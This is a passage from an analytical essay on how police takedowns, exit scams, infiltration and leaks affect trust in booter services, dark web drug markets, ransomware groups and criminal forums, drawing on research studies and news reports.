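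Christmas is a bigger problem for measuring the effect of seizures. Police often seize booters in December because gamers buy more attacks during the holidays, but recorded attacks often dip around then anyway. In the Hopscotch model, attacks were 37% below the expected level around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, which is almost as large as the fall a year later. Netscout's data had similar dips in both years. But AmpPot recorded no dip in 2021, and all four sources recorded a significant one in 2022. Vu and colleagues conclude that the seizures probably reduced attacks, but that the measured fall is an upper bound on their effect.

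They also chose the length of the takedown's effect partly by testing which start and end dates fitted best, which makes it easier to find an effect that looks significant. The agreement between four separate sources is therefore more convincing than any single test.

None of the sources showed a significant effect for the May 2023 round. Even if the December estimates are too high, the two rounds probably did differ in effect, because the number of booters that returned also differed.

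### What happened to trust

The booters that reopened after December 2022 had clearly lost more than equipment. They had working equipment within days, and often almost the same name, but they received 80% to 90% fewer visits than before.

Some former customers were probably afraid, but others may not have known where to find a working booter. A popular site that listed booters closed soon after the first seizures, and booters announced their new addresses on Telegram channels that not everyone followed. About 75% of the internet addresses that connected to the seized sites connected to only one of them, so many customers may have known of just one booter. One customer, probably a reseller, can't have lost trust in a seized booter because he didn't know it had closed. His program was still sending it orders months later.

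Britain's National Crime Agency tried to create fear directly by setting up fake booters. Police had run covert criminal sites before. After the drug market AlphaBay was closed in 2017, its users moved to Hansa without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring it. That operation gathered evidence, while the fake booters were mainly meant to make customers suspicious of every other booter. People who registered received a warning, and police visited a few of them. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, after which traffic dropped off. In March 2023 the agency announced that it had been running them.

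A Hackforums member then warned others to avoid booter sites because the agency was setting traps. In the model's terms, his estimate of q had risen for every booter, including the real ones. He also thought that the criminals running them would keep making plenty of money. Other members talked more about the risk of arrest than they had five years earlier, when the usual view was that British police lacked the skill to catch anyone. Few still believed that booters were legal.

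These posts were few, though, and Hackforums had banned booter adverts in 2016, so most customers had probably gone elsewhere. The Telegram channels are more direct evidence of the market. Messages on the seized booters' channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months, and customers replied less often. Two operators openly gave up and tried to sell their software or find freelance programming work. Another wrote, the day after the first seizures, that his illegal income was risky and couldn't last.

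Attacks still recovered within about six weeks, so customers or newcomers must have found other suppliers. The two largest booters, whose attacks made up more than half of those that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures at roughly their old size. New small booters accounted for most of the recovery. The seizures therefore took customers away from particular booters but did no lasting damage to people's trust in booters in general.

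### A brief interruption or a lasting cost?

This evidence could mean that takedowns only interrupt trade. Drug sales recovered within days or weeks, and booter attacks within six weeks. A takedown that cuts attacks by 30% for six weeks and then has no further effect would prevent about 3.5% of a year's attacks. Four such takedowns a year would prevent about 14%, but only if each worked as well as the one in December 2022. The takedown after that one was less effective.

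Alternatively, repeated takedowns may slowly weaken a market. Nearly half of the booters seized in December 2022 never returned, and the rest had to find new customers. Each round also frightens some people who were never very committed. Most booter customers seem to fall into this group, since only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies that hide a visitor's location, and none came through Tor, the software used to reach the dark web. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post summarising the research by Vu and colleagues, argues that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers.

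Police have since continued to act against booters under the name Operation PowerOFF, seizing 27 more in December 2024. On 13 April 2026, authorities in 21 countries took down 53 web addresses, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings to identified users, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions. Seized databases held details of about three million accounts, Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026) reports. That is about one warning for every 40 accounts, though the share of people warned would be higher if many had several accounts. In *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, counted more than 100 addresses seized in four years. Police are taking a similar approach to rented malware under Operation Endgame, with another round in June 2026, according to Eurojust's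 *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

Some booters survive takedowns, and each one they survive adds to the long history that reassures their customers. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that US authorities seized an address belonging to NightmareStresser in 2022 and had to seize the service again in September 2026. By then it was advertising itself as the "longest-running" and "most respected" platform of its kind, and outside experts said it had more than 550,000 users.

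The statistical models can't show whether repeated takedowns gradually weaken the market. They detect sudden falls well, but a slow loss of customers over several years would look like part of the ordinary trend. There is also no comparable booter market that police have left alone. Figures from dark web markets are only suggestive. ITPro's *Dark web markets consolidate as competition takes its toll* (2020) reports a Chainalysis estimate that purchases fell from around 13 million in 2019 to just over nine million in 2020, while revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. The average payment therefore rose from about $108 to $167, which is consistent with casual buyers leaving. But the 2020 figures stop in November, and the pandemic could also have changed buying habits.

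Takedowns probably drive out casual users and less committed operators, but they haven't been shown to reduce the total amount of crime for long. How much this lack of a lasting reduction matters depends on the crime. Teenagers who stop buying attacks may avoid a criminal career, so having fewer customers would be a gain even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Ransomware affiliates, who can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars from one victim, are more like the heavy traders who moved to a new market within days. LockBit, for example, was back online a week after police took over its servers in Operation Cronos in 2024.

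Warnings may deter casual users better than seizures do. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, which is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended, and similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

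The effect of a personal warning might last longer than that of an advert, because the recipient learns that the police know who he is. Police could test this by warning a random half of the users in one seized database. When they seized the next booter, they could check how many people from each half had kept buying attacks, although some would have signed up under new names.

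## Exit scams and the redesign of payment

Exit scams closed more of the markets that ElBahrawy and colleagues followed than police raids did. In these scams, the market's operators took money from users who were paying them for protection against theft.

### Why managers run

A drug market holds its users' money in accounts and in escrow. Buyers pay bitcoin into an account on the site before they shop, and sellers' earnings stay in similar accounts until the sellers withdraw them. The market keeps payments in escrow while parcels are in the post. Users see a balance, but the managers control the coins and can block withdrawals at any time.

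Under the earlier model of cheating, managers gain by running off with the money they hold once it exceeds the commission they still expect to earn. Suppose a market earns $200,000 a week in commission and holds $15 million. If it has a 1% chance of closing each week, its managers can expect about 100 more weeks and $20 million, so they gain more by staying. If police pressure raises that chance to 2%, they can expect only about 50 weeks and $10 million, which is less than the $15 million they could take. Worried customers may then withdraw their money, which reduces the temptation to run, but managers who expect this have a reason to lock the accounts first.

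Evolution was the largest drug market of its day and had a reputation for stability and professionalism. In mid-March 2015 it stopped allowing withdrawals and blamed technical difficulties. Traders began to realise what was happening after two or three days. Within a week the site was gone, along with an estimated 130,000 bitcoins, then worth about $34 million.

Its main rival, Agora, closed five months later and returned its users' money. According to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017), Agora's administrators cited security concerns and said the closure was temporary. If they hoped to reopen, they still had a reputation to protect. Without that hope, the model would have predicted a theft, because Agora had become the largest market and its managers were giving up its commissions anyway.

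### What a lost rating costs

Evolution's disappearance gave economists an unusual chance to measure what a good rating is worth, because its sellers lost their ratings through no fault of their own. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) followed these sellers in *Dealing with Uncertainty*. Comparing sellers with high and low ratings doesn't work well, because nearly everyone who stays in business has a rating close to 100, and buyers may judge expensive goods more harshly.

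The researchers used listings from July 2014 to July 2015 on Evolution and Agora, which together had more than 90% of the market. Sellers published a PGP key, a long code that buyers used to encrypt their postal addresses. Each key is unique, so the researchers could recognise an Evolution seller who opened a new account on Agora. These sellers offered much the same goods as before, but Agora treated them as beginners. Before Evolution's exit, their most common rating was 99.5 or above. A month later it was around 93, which put them in the bottom 15%.

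Eschenbaum and Liebert then compared each item's price before and after the move, counting one seller's offer of one drug in one quantity as an item. They allowed for price changes across both markets in the same week. The analysis covered 6,656 items of cannabis, cocaine and amphetamine.

Prices fell gradually, by up to 9% after seven to nine weeks, and returned to normal after about three months. New sellers take about that long to earn a high rating. Sellers who moved lost an estimated average of $4,800 each in revenue, or $2,900 counting only sales that led to a review.

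To put a price on the rating itself, the researchers estimated a model that can be simplified to

log(price) = item + week + β log(rating),

using only the change in ratings that the exit had caused. They found a β of 1.04, so a seller whose rating rises by 1% can charge about 1% more, or 37 cents on the average price of $36.50. An ordinary comparison that ignored the exit gave a β of 0.006, which is practically nothing.

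The higher estimate is uncertain, though, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 2.11, which just includes zero. The estimates for the three separate drugs range from 0.5 to 2.25, and none is statistically significant. The revenue figures are also partly guesses, because Agora published sales only in ranges such as 100 to 150. Only about 10% of the sellers who had worked solely on Evolution moved to Agora, and they had better ratings than most, so the results describe what good sellers lose.

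The method also assumes that the sellers' move affected prices only by changing their ratings. But these sellers had just been robbed, and some may have cut prices to raise cash or to attract buyers who had never heard of them. The timing fits the assumption poorly too, since ratings were lowest right after the move but prices were lowest about two months later. Perhaps sellers were slow to accept that they had to charge less.

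A seller who moves to another market may keep some of his reputation, because he can use his old key to prove who he is. In *Reputation transferability across contexts*, Norbutas and colleagues (2020) linked more than 7,500 seller accounts on the Agora, AlphaBay and Abraxas markets over three years. The sellers who kept their identity when they moved were mostly the successful ones, and their past reputation gave them an advantage over newcomers.

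This is compatible with the fall in prices after Evolution closed, because Norbutas and colleagues compared sellers who moved with beginners, whereas Eschenbaum and Liebert compared them with how they had done before. A seller who moves can be worse off than before but still better off than a beginner. However, part of the advantage may come from skill or existing customers. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, which covers more than a decade of markets, found that quick early revenue predicted a seller's later success better than feedback scores did.

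If sellers can take their reputation to another market, they have a reason to stay honest even when they expect the current one to close. Managers planning an exit scam lack this incentive because their own reputation is tied to the market.

### BlackCat and the $22 million ransom

A ransomware operator may go from holding almost nothing to holding a victim's whole payment within a day. BlackCat had attacked more than 1,000 organisations by December 2023, when the FBI announced that it had gained access to the group's network and seized several of its websites. The FBI had also developed a decryption tool and offered it to more than 500 victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Prolific ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Variant*, this spared victims about $68 million in ransom demands.

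BlackCat briefly took its main site back the same day. The FBI and the group both had the cryptographic keys to its dark web address, so whoever had published there last controlled it. Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about computer crime, reported that BlackCat posted an offer to let affiliates keep 90% of each ransom instead of 60% to 80%, and to keep their accounts in data centres isolated from each other. Affiliates could now attack hospitals and even nuclear power plants, and the only remaining ban was on attacking Russia and other former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States.

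BlackCat was in effect paying affiliates more to accept a greater risk of exposure. But this also made honesty less profitable for BlackCat, because an operator that used to keep 20% of each ransom would now keep 10%.

BlackCat's affiliates kept working. The group leaked data from nearly 70 victims from mid-December, and healthcare organisations were the most common among them, according to Industrial Cyber's *US agencies update advisory on ALPHV Blackcat ransomware targeting healthcare sector*. The agencies thought this was probably a response to the group's call to attack hospitals. In the third week of February 2024, an affiliate's attack shut down systems at Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company, and disrupted prescription drug supplies across the United States.

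On 1 March, about $22 million in bitcoin arrived at an address that researchers had linked to BlackCat. Two days later, an affiliate called Notchy complained on Ramp, a Russian-language forum, that BlackCat had kept the entire ransom and suspended his account (Krebs on Security, 2024). He added that he still had the four terabytes of data that Change Healthcare had paid to have deleted. UnitedHealth's chief executive later confirmed the payment to the US Senate, according to The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*.

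On 5 March, a BlackCat representative told the forum that the group was closing, had found a buyer for its source code, and "got screwed by the feds". Its website now displayed a seizure notice, but the US Justice Department, Europol and Britain's National Crime Agency all denied involvement, according to The Record's *Europol, DOJ, NCA deny involvement in recent AlphV/BlackCat 'shutdown'*. Fabian Wosar, a researcher at the security company Emsisoft, examined the page's code and concluded that someone had copied the notice from the real one posted in December. The forum administrator judging Notchy's complaint wrote "This is an exit scam" and closed the case.

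If the 90% rate applied, BlackCat owed Notchy $19.8 million of the $22 million ransom and was entitled to $2.2 million. It would have needed ten ransoms of that size to earn $22 million from its own share. Its operators also had a new reason to expect that the group would not last long, since police had taken over LockBit's site less than two weeks before the payment.

This sequence fits the idea that police pressure encourages exit scams, but it doesn't prove that the FBI's operation caused this one. A payment that large might have tempted even operators who felt safe. REvil and other services have also robbed affiliates, according to Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future. Several experts expected BlackCat's operators to return under another name, in which case they were giving up only a damaged brand.

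The criminals' falling-out did not help the victims of the data theft. RansomHub, a newer ransomware service, soon listed Change Healthcare as a victim and offered the four terabytes of stolen data for sale. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight* suggests that cheated affiliates may have moved to RansomHub to collect their money, or that RansomHub may have been BlackCat under a new name.

The FBI's operation may have made hospitals less safe for a time, because BlackCat responded by removing its restrictions on attacking them. That harm must be weighed against the money and time that the decryption tool saved. Retaliation against the public is a particular danger when a takedown leaves the operators free.

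### Letting the affiliate collect

RansomHub let affiliates avoid Notchy's problem by receiving the ransom directly or having it split at the moment of payment, according to GuidePoint Security's *RansomSnub*. The operators therefore never held the affiliate's share. LockBit already had a similar rule, whereas other services typically paid themselves before their affiliates, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*.

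RansomHub first advertised on Ramp in early February 2024, promising affiliates 90% of each ransom, according to Recorded Future's *RansomHub Draws in Affiliates with Multi-OS Capability and High Commission Rates* (2024). That was about a month before BlackCat closed, so the offer wasn't necessarily a response to BlackCat's theft. By June RansomHub had listed 45 victims in 18 countries, and it later became the most prolific ransomware service.

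RansomHub's payment rule probably helped it grow, but so did its timing. Sophos' *GOLD HUBBARD* attributes much of the growth to affiliates who left LockBit after the police operation and BlackCat after its exit. They needed a new service just as RansomHub was recruiting, and many would presumably have considered one that paid them 90% of each ransom, even if it had collected the money itself.

RansomHub's sites went offline on 31 March 2025. Its spokesman on Ramp, Koley, had posted regularly but fell silent the next day. Affiliates in the middle of negotiations moved their victims to other chat sites, some of them run by rival groups. On 2 April DragonForce, a rival service, announced that RansomHub had decided to move to DragonForce's equipment. In the same post it asked RansomHub to consider its offer, so it was unclear from the post whether there was a deal.

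RansomHub's closure was probably the most prominent suspected exit scam by a ransomware service in 2025. Some forum members feared a repeat of BlackCat's exit, according to ZeroFox, a security company. Others suspected that DragonForce had attacked RansomHub. An outside expert quoted by SC Media thought that RansomHub's operators might have left to avoid the police or to prepare a new brand. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* calls the precise circumstances unclear. None of these accounts identifies a ransom that the operators stole.

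That is what one would expect if the payment rule worked, because the operators had little to take. Direct payment had protected affiliates' money from the operators, but affiliates still depended on RansomHub's chat portals and leak site for their work in progress, and they lost both without warning.

The security company Group-IB suggested that many of RansomHub's affiliates may have moved to Qilin, because the number of victims named on Qilin's leak site had doubled since February, according to The Hacker News' *RansomHub Went Dark* (2025). But RansomHub was still operating in February and March, so its closure can't explain any growth before April.

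### Who carries the risk instead

Criminals can redesign payment in several ways, but each leaves somebody exposed.

| Change | Theft it makes harder | Who carries the new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate collects the ransom | Operator keeps the affiliate's share | Operator, who may never receive its cut |
| Victim's payment goes to both at once | Either partner keeps the other's share | Either partner, if the other secretly gives the victim a different address |
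| Multi-signature escrow | Managers run off with payments for orders in progress | Buyer and seller, whose money may stay locked if the market closes during a dispute |
| Larger deposits from sellers | Sellers take payment and deliver nothing | Sellers, whose deposits the managers can steal |
| Smaller balances and shorter escrow | Managers run off with a large pot | Buyers, who may have to release payment before the goods arrive |

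Letting the affiliate collect the ransom makes sense partly because it leaves much less to steal. If the affiliate is owed 90% of a $22 million ransom, an operator who collects it can steal $19.8 million, while an affiliate who collects it can steal only $2.2 million. But police pressure then gives the affiliate more reason to keep the operator's share. If he expects the service to close next month, he has little reason to send it a cut today, and he can join one of many others if it expels him.

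In the usual form of multi-signature escrow, the buyer, the seller and the market each hold a key, and any two keys can release the money. The buyer and seller can complete a normal sale without the market. In a dispute, the market sides with one of them. The market's managers can't empty the escrow with their single key, but they can still steal from a buyer if they are secretly the seller. They would need to set up a fake seller and win customers for it, which is much slower than blocking everyone's withdrawals on the same day.

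This arrangement doesn't protect money that users leave in their ordinary accounts on the site. It also works less well for ransomware, because an operator and an affiliate would need a third party they both trusted to settle disputes. A forum guarantor could do this for a fee, but he would learn about the attack and the ransom.

Larger deposits discourage sellers from cheating but give a market's managers more to steal. If a market with 2,000 sellers raises its deposit by $1,000, the managers can steal another $2 million. A ransomware operator could leave a deposit with a forum to reassure affiliates, but the same problem arises. BlackCat apparently owed Notchy $19.8 million, so a deposit would have had to be about that large to deter it from keeping the money, and the forum's administrators would then have been tempted to steal the deposit.

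The simplest precaution against an exit scam is to keep balances small. Buyers can deposit only what they are about to spend, and sellers can withdraw their earnings every day, though each extra transfer costs a fee and leaves another trace on Bitcoin's ledger. The amount in escrow is harder to reduce. A market that takes $1 million in orders a day and holds each payment for 14 days has $14 million in escrow. Releasing payments after seven days would halve that, but buyers whose parcels took ten days would lose protection before they arrived.

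Some sellers on Agora avoided escrow by asking buyers to release payment before the goods arrived. This protected sellers from the market's managers but left buyers dependent on the seller's honesty. Established sellers could presumably demand this more easily than newcomers.

These changes can make criminals less vulnerable to each other, but none of them reduces the risk of arrest. An affiliate who receives his ransom directly still uses the operator's servers, and police who gain access to those servers can still read his messages.

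### Exit scams compared with police closures

A police closure may damage trust at least as much as an exit scam, even though the thief in an exit scam is the person users relied on to prevent theft. Both can cost users their balances, but a police closure also makes them worry that detectives are reading their messages. After an exit scam, a criminal can keep less money on the next site, but after a police closure he can do little about old messages that the police already have.

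The evidence doesn't suggest that exit scams do more lasting harm than police shutdowns. In the ledger study by ElBahrawy and colleagues, users moved to other markets in much the same way after both kinds of closure. After Evolution's exit, Eschenbaum and Liebert saw no drop in sales growth among existing Agora sellers, and market prices stayed level or rose slightly. Agora had lost sales four months earlier, after Operation Onymous, even though police hadn't seized it. On that comparison, the police operation did more than the exit scam to frighten people away from a market that was still running.

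One market's experience of two events is weak evidence, especially since Agora also gained when its only large competitor closed in March 2015. The formal test described earlier suggests the opposite conclusion, though Evolution's size may explain that result.

The low number of sellers who moved is also hard to interpret. About 10% of Evolution's sellers turned up on Agora, compared with the 8% of sellers who reappeared on Agora or Evolution within 12 weeks of Onymous. One might have expected more of them to reappear, because sellers had less reason to hide their identity after an exit scam and the researchers could recognise them by their keys even if they changed their names. Either most Evolution sellers gave up, or they went to smaller markets or started again with new keys.

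A fairer test would compare exit scams and raids at markets of similar size and follow the same sellers through both. Even then, some closures would be hard to classify. BlackCat's operators apparently robbed an affiliate less than three months after the FBI seized their sites, and then blamed the FBI for the closure.

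## Infiltration, informants and leaks

Police who gain access to a criminal server can close it at once or leave it running and watch. Meanwhile, its users keep naming their partners, customers and victims, because nothing seems to have changed. In the earlier model, the true chance of exposure, q, has risen but the users' estimate of it hasn't, so they make deals they would refuse if they knew the true risk. When police reveal what they did, users' estimate rises sharply, sometimes even for sites police have never infiltrated.

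However, announcing an infiltration usually ends the access it gave. Police therefore have to decide when causing fear is worth more than collecting further evidence.

### A drug market run by the police

In the summer of 2017, as part of Operation Bayonet, Dutch police took over Hansa, a fairly small drug market, and ran it for 27 days. According to *Lost in the Dream* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018), a tip about the location of a server had led them to the market. After a year's investigation, police arrested its administrators in Germany and copied its servers in Lithuania. While running the market, Dutch officers switched off the encryption of private messages, which let them read buyers' street addresses.

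In early July, the FBI took down AlphaBay, which had more than 40,000 sellers and 200,000 buyers. The FBI kept quiet about its involvement, and many AlphaBay users fled to Hansa. On 20 July, the FBI and the Dutch police announced what they had done.

To see how sellers reacted, van Wegberg and Verburgh studied Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. Its forum had been gaining about 20 users a day, and from July it gained more than 60 a day. They used Grams, a search engine that linked sellers across markets by username and PGP key, to check where all 220 sellers who joined in July and August had sold before. Half had come from AlphaBay, 8% had sold on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and 2% had come from Hansa alone. The other 40% had no traceable history.

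AlphaBay's closure looked like any other until 20 July, which makes it a useful comparison. Recognisable AlphaBay sellers arrived on Dream in large numbers straight after it closed. Around 22 July, sellers stopped arriving from Hansa, while the number with no history kept growing. Of the 131 sellers with a known past, 66% had kept both their name and their key, 20% had changed only the key, 8% had changed only the name, and 6% had changed both but left some other trace. Van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that sellers usually move and carry on after an ordinary closure, but that many who learned about Hansa abandoned their identities and started again.

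There are more ordinary explanations. Hansa was so much smaller than AlphaBay that few of its sellers would have moved to Dream anyway. A beginner also looks exactly like a veteran with a new name and key, and the researchers didn't know how many beginners joined Dream in a normal month. Some veterans were certainly hiding their identities, because a handful gave themselves away, for instance by registering a new key with an old email address. If half of the 89 sellers without a history were veterans, about a quarter of all the veterans who joined Dream had abandoned their reputations. They would have lost more than the Evolution sellers who took their old keys to Agora.

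Some of the distrust outlasted the summer. A year later, *Dark Web Marketplaces Dissolve Post-AlphaBay, Hansa Takedown* (Sheridan, 2018) described trade moving to smaller forums and individual chats. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* reported that Trend Micro later found widespread concern that police were monitoring markets or that managers were about to flee. But total trade on the markets that ElBahrawy and colleagues followed kept growing until late 2018, so plenty of people evidently continued to buy despite their worries.

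Sellers reacted differently when police closed Archetyp in 2025. GI-TOC reports that within hours they were on forums proving who they were. Archetyp had encouraged sellers to sign messages with their old keys, which let both buyers and police follow them from market to market. The sellers apparently feared losing customers more than being tracked by police, perhaps because no police force had announced that it had been running the market.

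### Keys from inside Hive

From July 2022 to January 2023, the FBI had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware service. It took decryption keys and passed them to victims, who could then recover their files without paying.

This could have given the operation away, since a victim who suddenly stops negotiating is a clue, but a weak one because many victims refuse to pay anyway. If 12 out of 20 victims normally refuse, one or two more would hardly stand out. Affiliates who noticed they were earning less could also have blamed bad luck or suspected the operator of hiding payments.

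A long infiltration allows some harm to the public to continue. Dutch police let people buy drugs on Hansa for nearly four weeks, and Hive's affiliates kept attacking organisations while the FBI watched. The decryption keys reduced the damage from Hive's attacks, but they couldn't undo the theft of victims' data or the days their systems were down.

### Is the new administrator a detective?

After an arrest, members of a forum may not know whether police control it. French police began watching the message server of XSS, a Russian-language forum, in July 2021, according to KELA, a company that monitors cybercrime. On 22 July 2025, Ukrainian police arrested the forum's alleged administrator in Kyiv. He was also said to be its trusted guarantor and arbitrator, so members lost the person who protected them from each other. They also learned that police had been reading their messages. KrebsOnSecurity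 (2025) described a frenzy of speculation and panic.

KELA's *XSS Forum After Takedown* (2025) describes what happened after police seized the forum's ordinary web address. The dark web version stayed up, and members rushed to delete old posts. On 3 August a new administrator announced that he had moved everything safely to new servers. The old moderators told members that police had seized the whole forum, and invited them to a replacement called DamageLib. The new administrator then banned those moderators and appointed others whom hardly anyone knew, including one who had registered on 4 August. The new moderators began banning long-standing members who complained.

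By 27 August DamageLib had 33,487 users, about two-thirds as many as XSS. But they had posted only 3,107 public messages in its first month, compared with more than 14,400 on XSS in the month before its seizure. Many people had evidently joined without trusting the other members. DamageLib's administrators first told people not to use their XSS nicknames, to make them harder to trace. They later reserved the old names for members who could prove they owned them, to stop others from impersonating well-known criminals.

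Deposits had made XSS sellers more trustworthy, but the forum's new administrator said he couldn't repay them all. Members estimated that the forum owed about $6.2 million, yet he received withdrawal requests for only about $843,000. Some depositors had probably left or gone to prison long before. Others may have thought it unwise to give a payment address to someone who might be a detective.

A well-known figure called Stallman agreed to moderate the new XSS. A DamageLib account called Stallman2, which KELA treats as his, claimed that police controlled XSS and that he was staying only to get back his deposit, which was held as a guarantee.

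### The seizures of 2026

Stallman also ran Ramp, the forum where BlackCat's affiliate had complained about the missing $22 million. It was the only known dark web forum that explicitly allowed advertisements for ransomware services, according to ZeroFox's *FBI Seizes Dark Web Forum RAMP*. The FBI seized it on 28 January 2026. Stallman confirmed the seizure and said he wouldn't rebuild the forum.

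Members immediately began accusing Stallman of staging the closure or cooperating with the police, according to *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026), by the security company Rapid7. Screenshots of what seemed to be the forum's database appeared on Telegram. Several former members said that parts looked genuine, but Stallman called the screenshots fake. According to one rumour, he was trying to sell the database for ten bitcoins. Rapid7 knows of no public evidence that Ramp was a honeypot, a site that police secretly run to attract criminals, but Stallman could not have proved his innocence even if he had done nothing wrong.

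Authorities closed LeakBase, a forum for stolen data, on 3 and 4 March. They seized accounts, private messages and logs of users' internet addresses, according to the FBI statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice says authorities in 14 countries took part and sent "prevention messages" to members. Police carried out about 100 enforcement actions, including some against 37 of the most active users. They also contacted several suspects through the online channels the suspects used for crime, according to Piracy Monitor's *Multi-national operation dismantles Leakbase*.

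In Operation Endgame, the campaign against rented malware, police post videos on the campaign's public website that address members of criminal groups and invite them to get in touch. The messages come with evidence that police can reach these groups. *Crackdowns and takedowns* (Crooke, 2025) reports that in the first round, in May 2024, authorities took down 100 servers and arrested four people, one of whom had earned at least $70 million by renting out equipment for ransomware attacks. In the June 2026 round, they recovered 27 million stolen logins and froze €41 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Opération Endgame* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

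A police invitation to become an informant can make a criminal's partners distrust him even if he declines. If he tells them about it, they may stop dealing with him. If he keeps quiet and they find out, he looks like an informant. They also can't be sure he would tell them if he had accepted. This probably works only if the criminals believe the police know who they are. A warning that includes a suspect's real name is much harder to dismiss than a general appeal.

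### A partner who talks

A seized server may not show who is behind a nickname or which messages matter, but informants can explain both. They can also damage trust more personally, because their partners chose to rely on them.

ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, has twice had an apparent informant. In November 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs identified a 16-year-old in Jordan as "Rey", one of its key figures. The teenager told Krebs that he had given up extortion and was cooperating with law enforcement. The group went on to claim an attack on the game developer Rockstar Games and, in May 2026, one on the education tool Canvas that disrupted schools across the United States. In September it said it had stolen data on every FBI employee.

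Jordanian authorities then detained Rey, according to three unnamed people cited in *ShinyHunters hacker in FBI data theft detained in Jordan, cooperating with bureau* (Winter, Satter and Vicens, 2026). One of them said Rey was taking investigators through his devices and messages to help them find the group's other members. Dutch police had also arrested another alleged member. The group's leak site disappeared the next day, and people using an email address linked to ShinyHunters said the group was backing down.

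*Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group was back on Telegram by 5 October, promising to revive an old forum to replace its leak site. Greig also cites a report by Krebs that the two suspects had been fighting for control of the group. If so, trust among the group's leaders was already poor before the arrests.

The group kept going after Rey, a leading member, first said publicly that he was talking to the police. This doesn't show that informants are harmless to such groups, because his partners may not have believed him, or may have stopped telling him anything useful. No one outside the investigation knows how much he gave the police in 2025.

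The news reports may also have made evidence harder to collect. Once the remaining members read that Rey was helping the FBI, they had reason to change accounts and destroy messages. Naming an informant in the news causes more suspicion, but he collects better evidence when his partners don't suspect him. The FBI declined to comment on the detention, so it's unclear whether officials wanted it known.

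### Leaks that police didn't make

Criminals' secrets also come out when insiders or rivals publish them. In February 2022, a leaker who sided with Ukraine published Conti's internal chats after the group declared its support for Russia's invasion. In February 2025, someone published the chats of Black Basta, another ransomware group, and accused it of attacking Russian banks. An unknown hacker stole LockBit's negotiation records the same year. Conti soon gave up its name, but researchers think that some of its members went on to form Black Basta, so the 2022 leak may have damaged the brand more than relationships within the group.

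In September 2026 ShinyHunters reportedly broke into and defaced the leak site of Cl0p, an older extortion group. According to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026), the intruders demanded money and a public apology, and threatened to raise their demands every 24 hours. They claimed to have Cl0p's source code, internal logs and the private keys to its dark web address. As in the contest between BlackCat and the FBI, anyone with those keys could publish a false version of the site. Victims and partners would then struggle to tell whether they were dealing with the real group. Researchers were also unsure who the intruders were, because a rival may have been using the ShinyHunters name.

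Handing a forum to a new administrator can also cause a leak. In December 2026 a rival published data from the latest version of BreachForums, an English-language forum for stolen data. According to Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach*, it contained private messages and 711,000 email addresses, some belonging to people who only appeared in other users' posts. In another account, which *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August* (Paganini, 2026) attributes to Ransomnews, somebody copied the data on 11 August, as a new administrator took over. If that's right, the handover exposed members who had trusted the old administrator and had no say in the change.

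Extortionists also need their victims' trust, and the leaked chats of the Silent Ransom Group especially damage that trust. The group has largely stopped encrypting victims' data and instead threatens to publish what it steals. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret, so the leak exposed them even though the group may have kept its promise.

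Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, puts the median payment among its cases in the third quarter of 2026 at $400,000. For a company that would lose $2 million from publicity, paying that much is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of publicity by at least 20 percentage points. Even an extortionist who keeps his word may not be able to lower it that much if he can't protect his own chats. If the theft becomes public anyway, having paid can make matters worse, because the company must also explain to clients why it paid to hide the theft.

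There is no sign yet that the leak has changed victims' behaviour. Nearly 80% of Coveware's cases ended without payment, but the share of victims paying rose slightly that quarter, within its normal range. Coveware expects some groups to return to simpler forms of disruption if victims stop paying for promises to keep stolen data private. Such disruption could harm a hospital more than the theft of its data.

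### How long does suspicion last?

Crooke thinks takedowns affect criminals mainly in the short term, and BreachForums is a good example. US authorities seized several of its addresses on 15 May 2024, and it reopened two weeks later. Sophos' *Taking the shine off BreachForums* notes that users at first suspected the forum was a honeypot but eventually accepted it as genuine. It then ran until April 2025.

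A little probability explains why suspicion can fade without anyone disproving it. Let p be the chance that a member gives to the forum being a trap, and a the chance that a trap would give itself away in any month, for instance through a wave of arrests. After n quiet months, he should put the chance at

p(1 − a)ⁿ / [p(1 − a)ⁿ + 1 − p].

If p starts at 50% and a is 20%, six quiet months bring his suspicion down to 21%. If a is only 2%, it is still 47%. So the silence should reassure him only if he thinks the police would act quickly. The French police watched XSS's message server for four years before the arrest, which suggests they can wait much longer than he might expect.

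Members may return to a forum they still suspect, because the alternatives look no safer. Visits to Exploit, another Russian-language forum, rose by about 24% when XSS got into trouble, but soon began returning to normal. Some people suspected that Exploit was a honeypot too. When every forum seems equally dangerous, a criminal has to accept the risk or stop trading with strangers.

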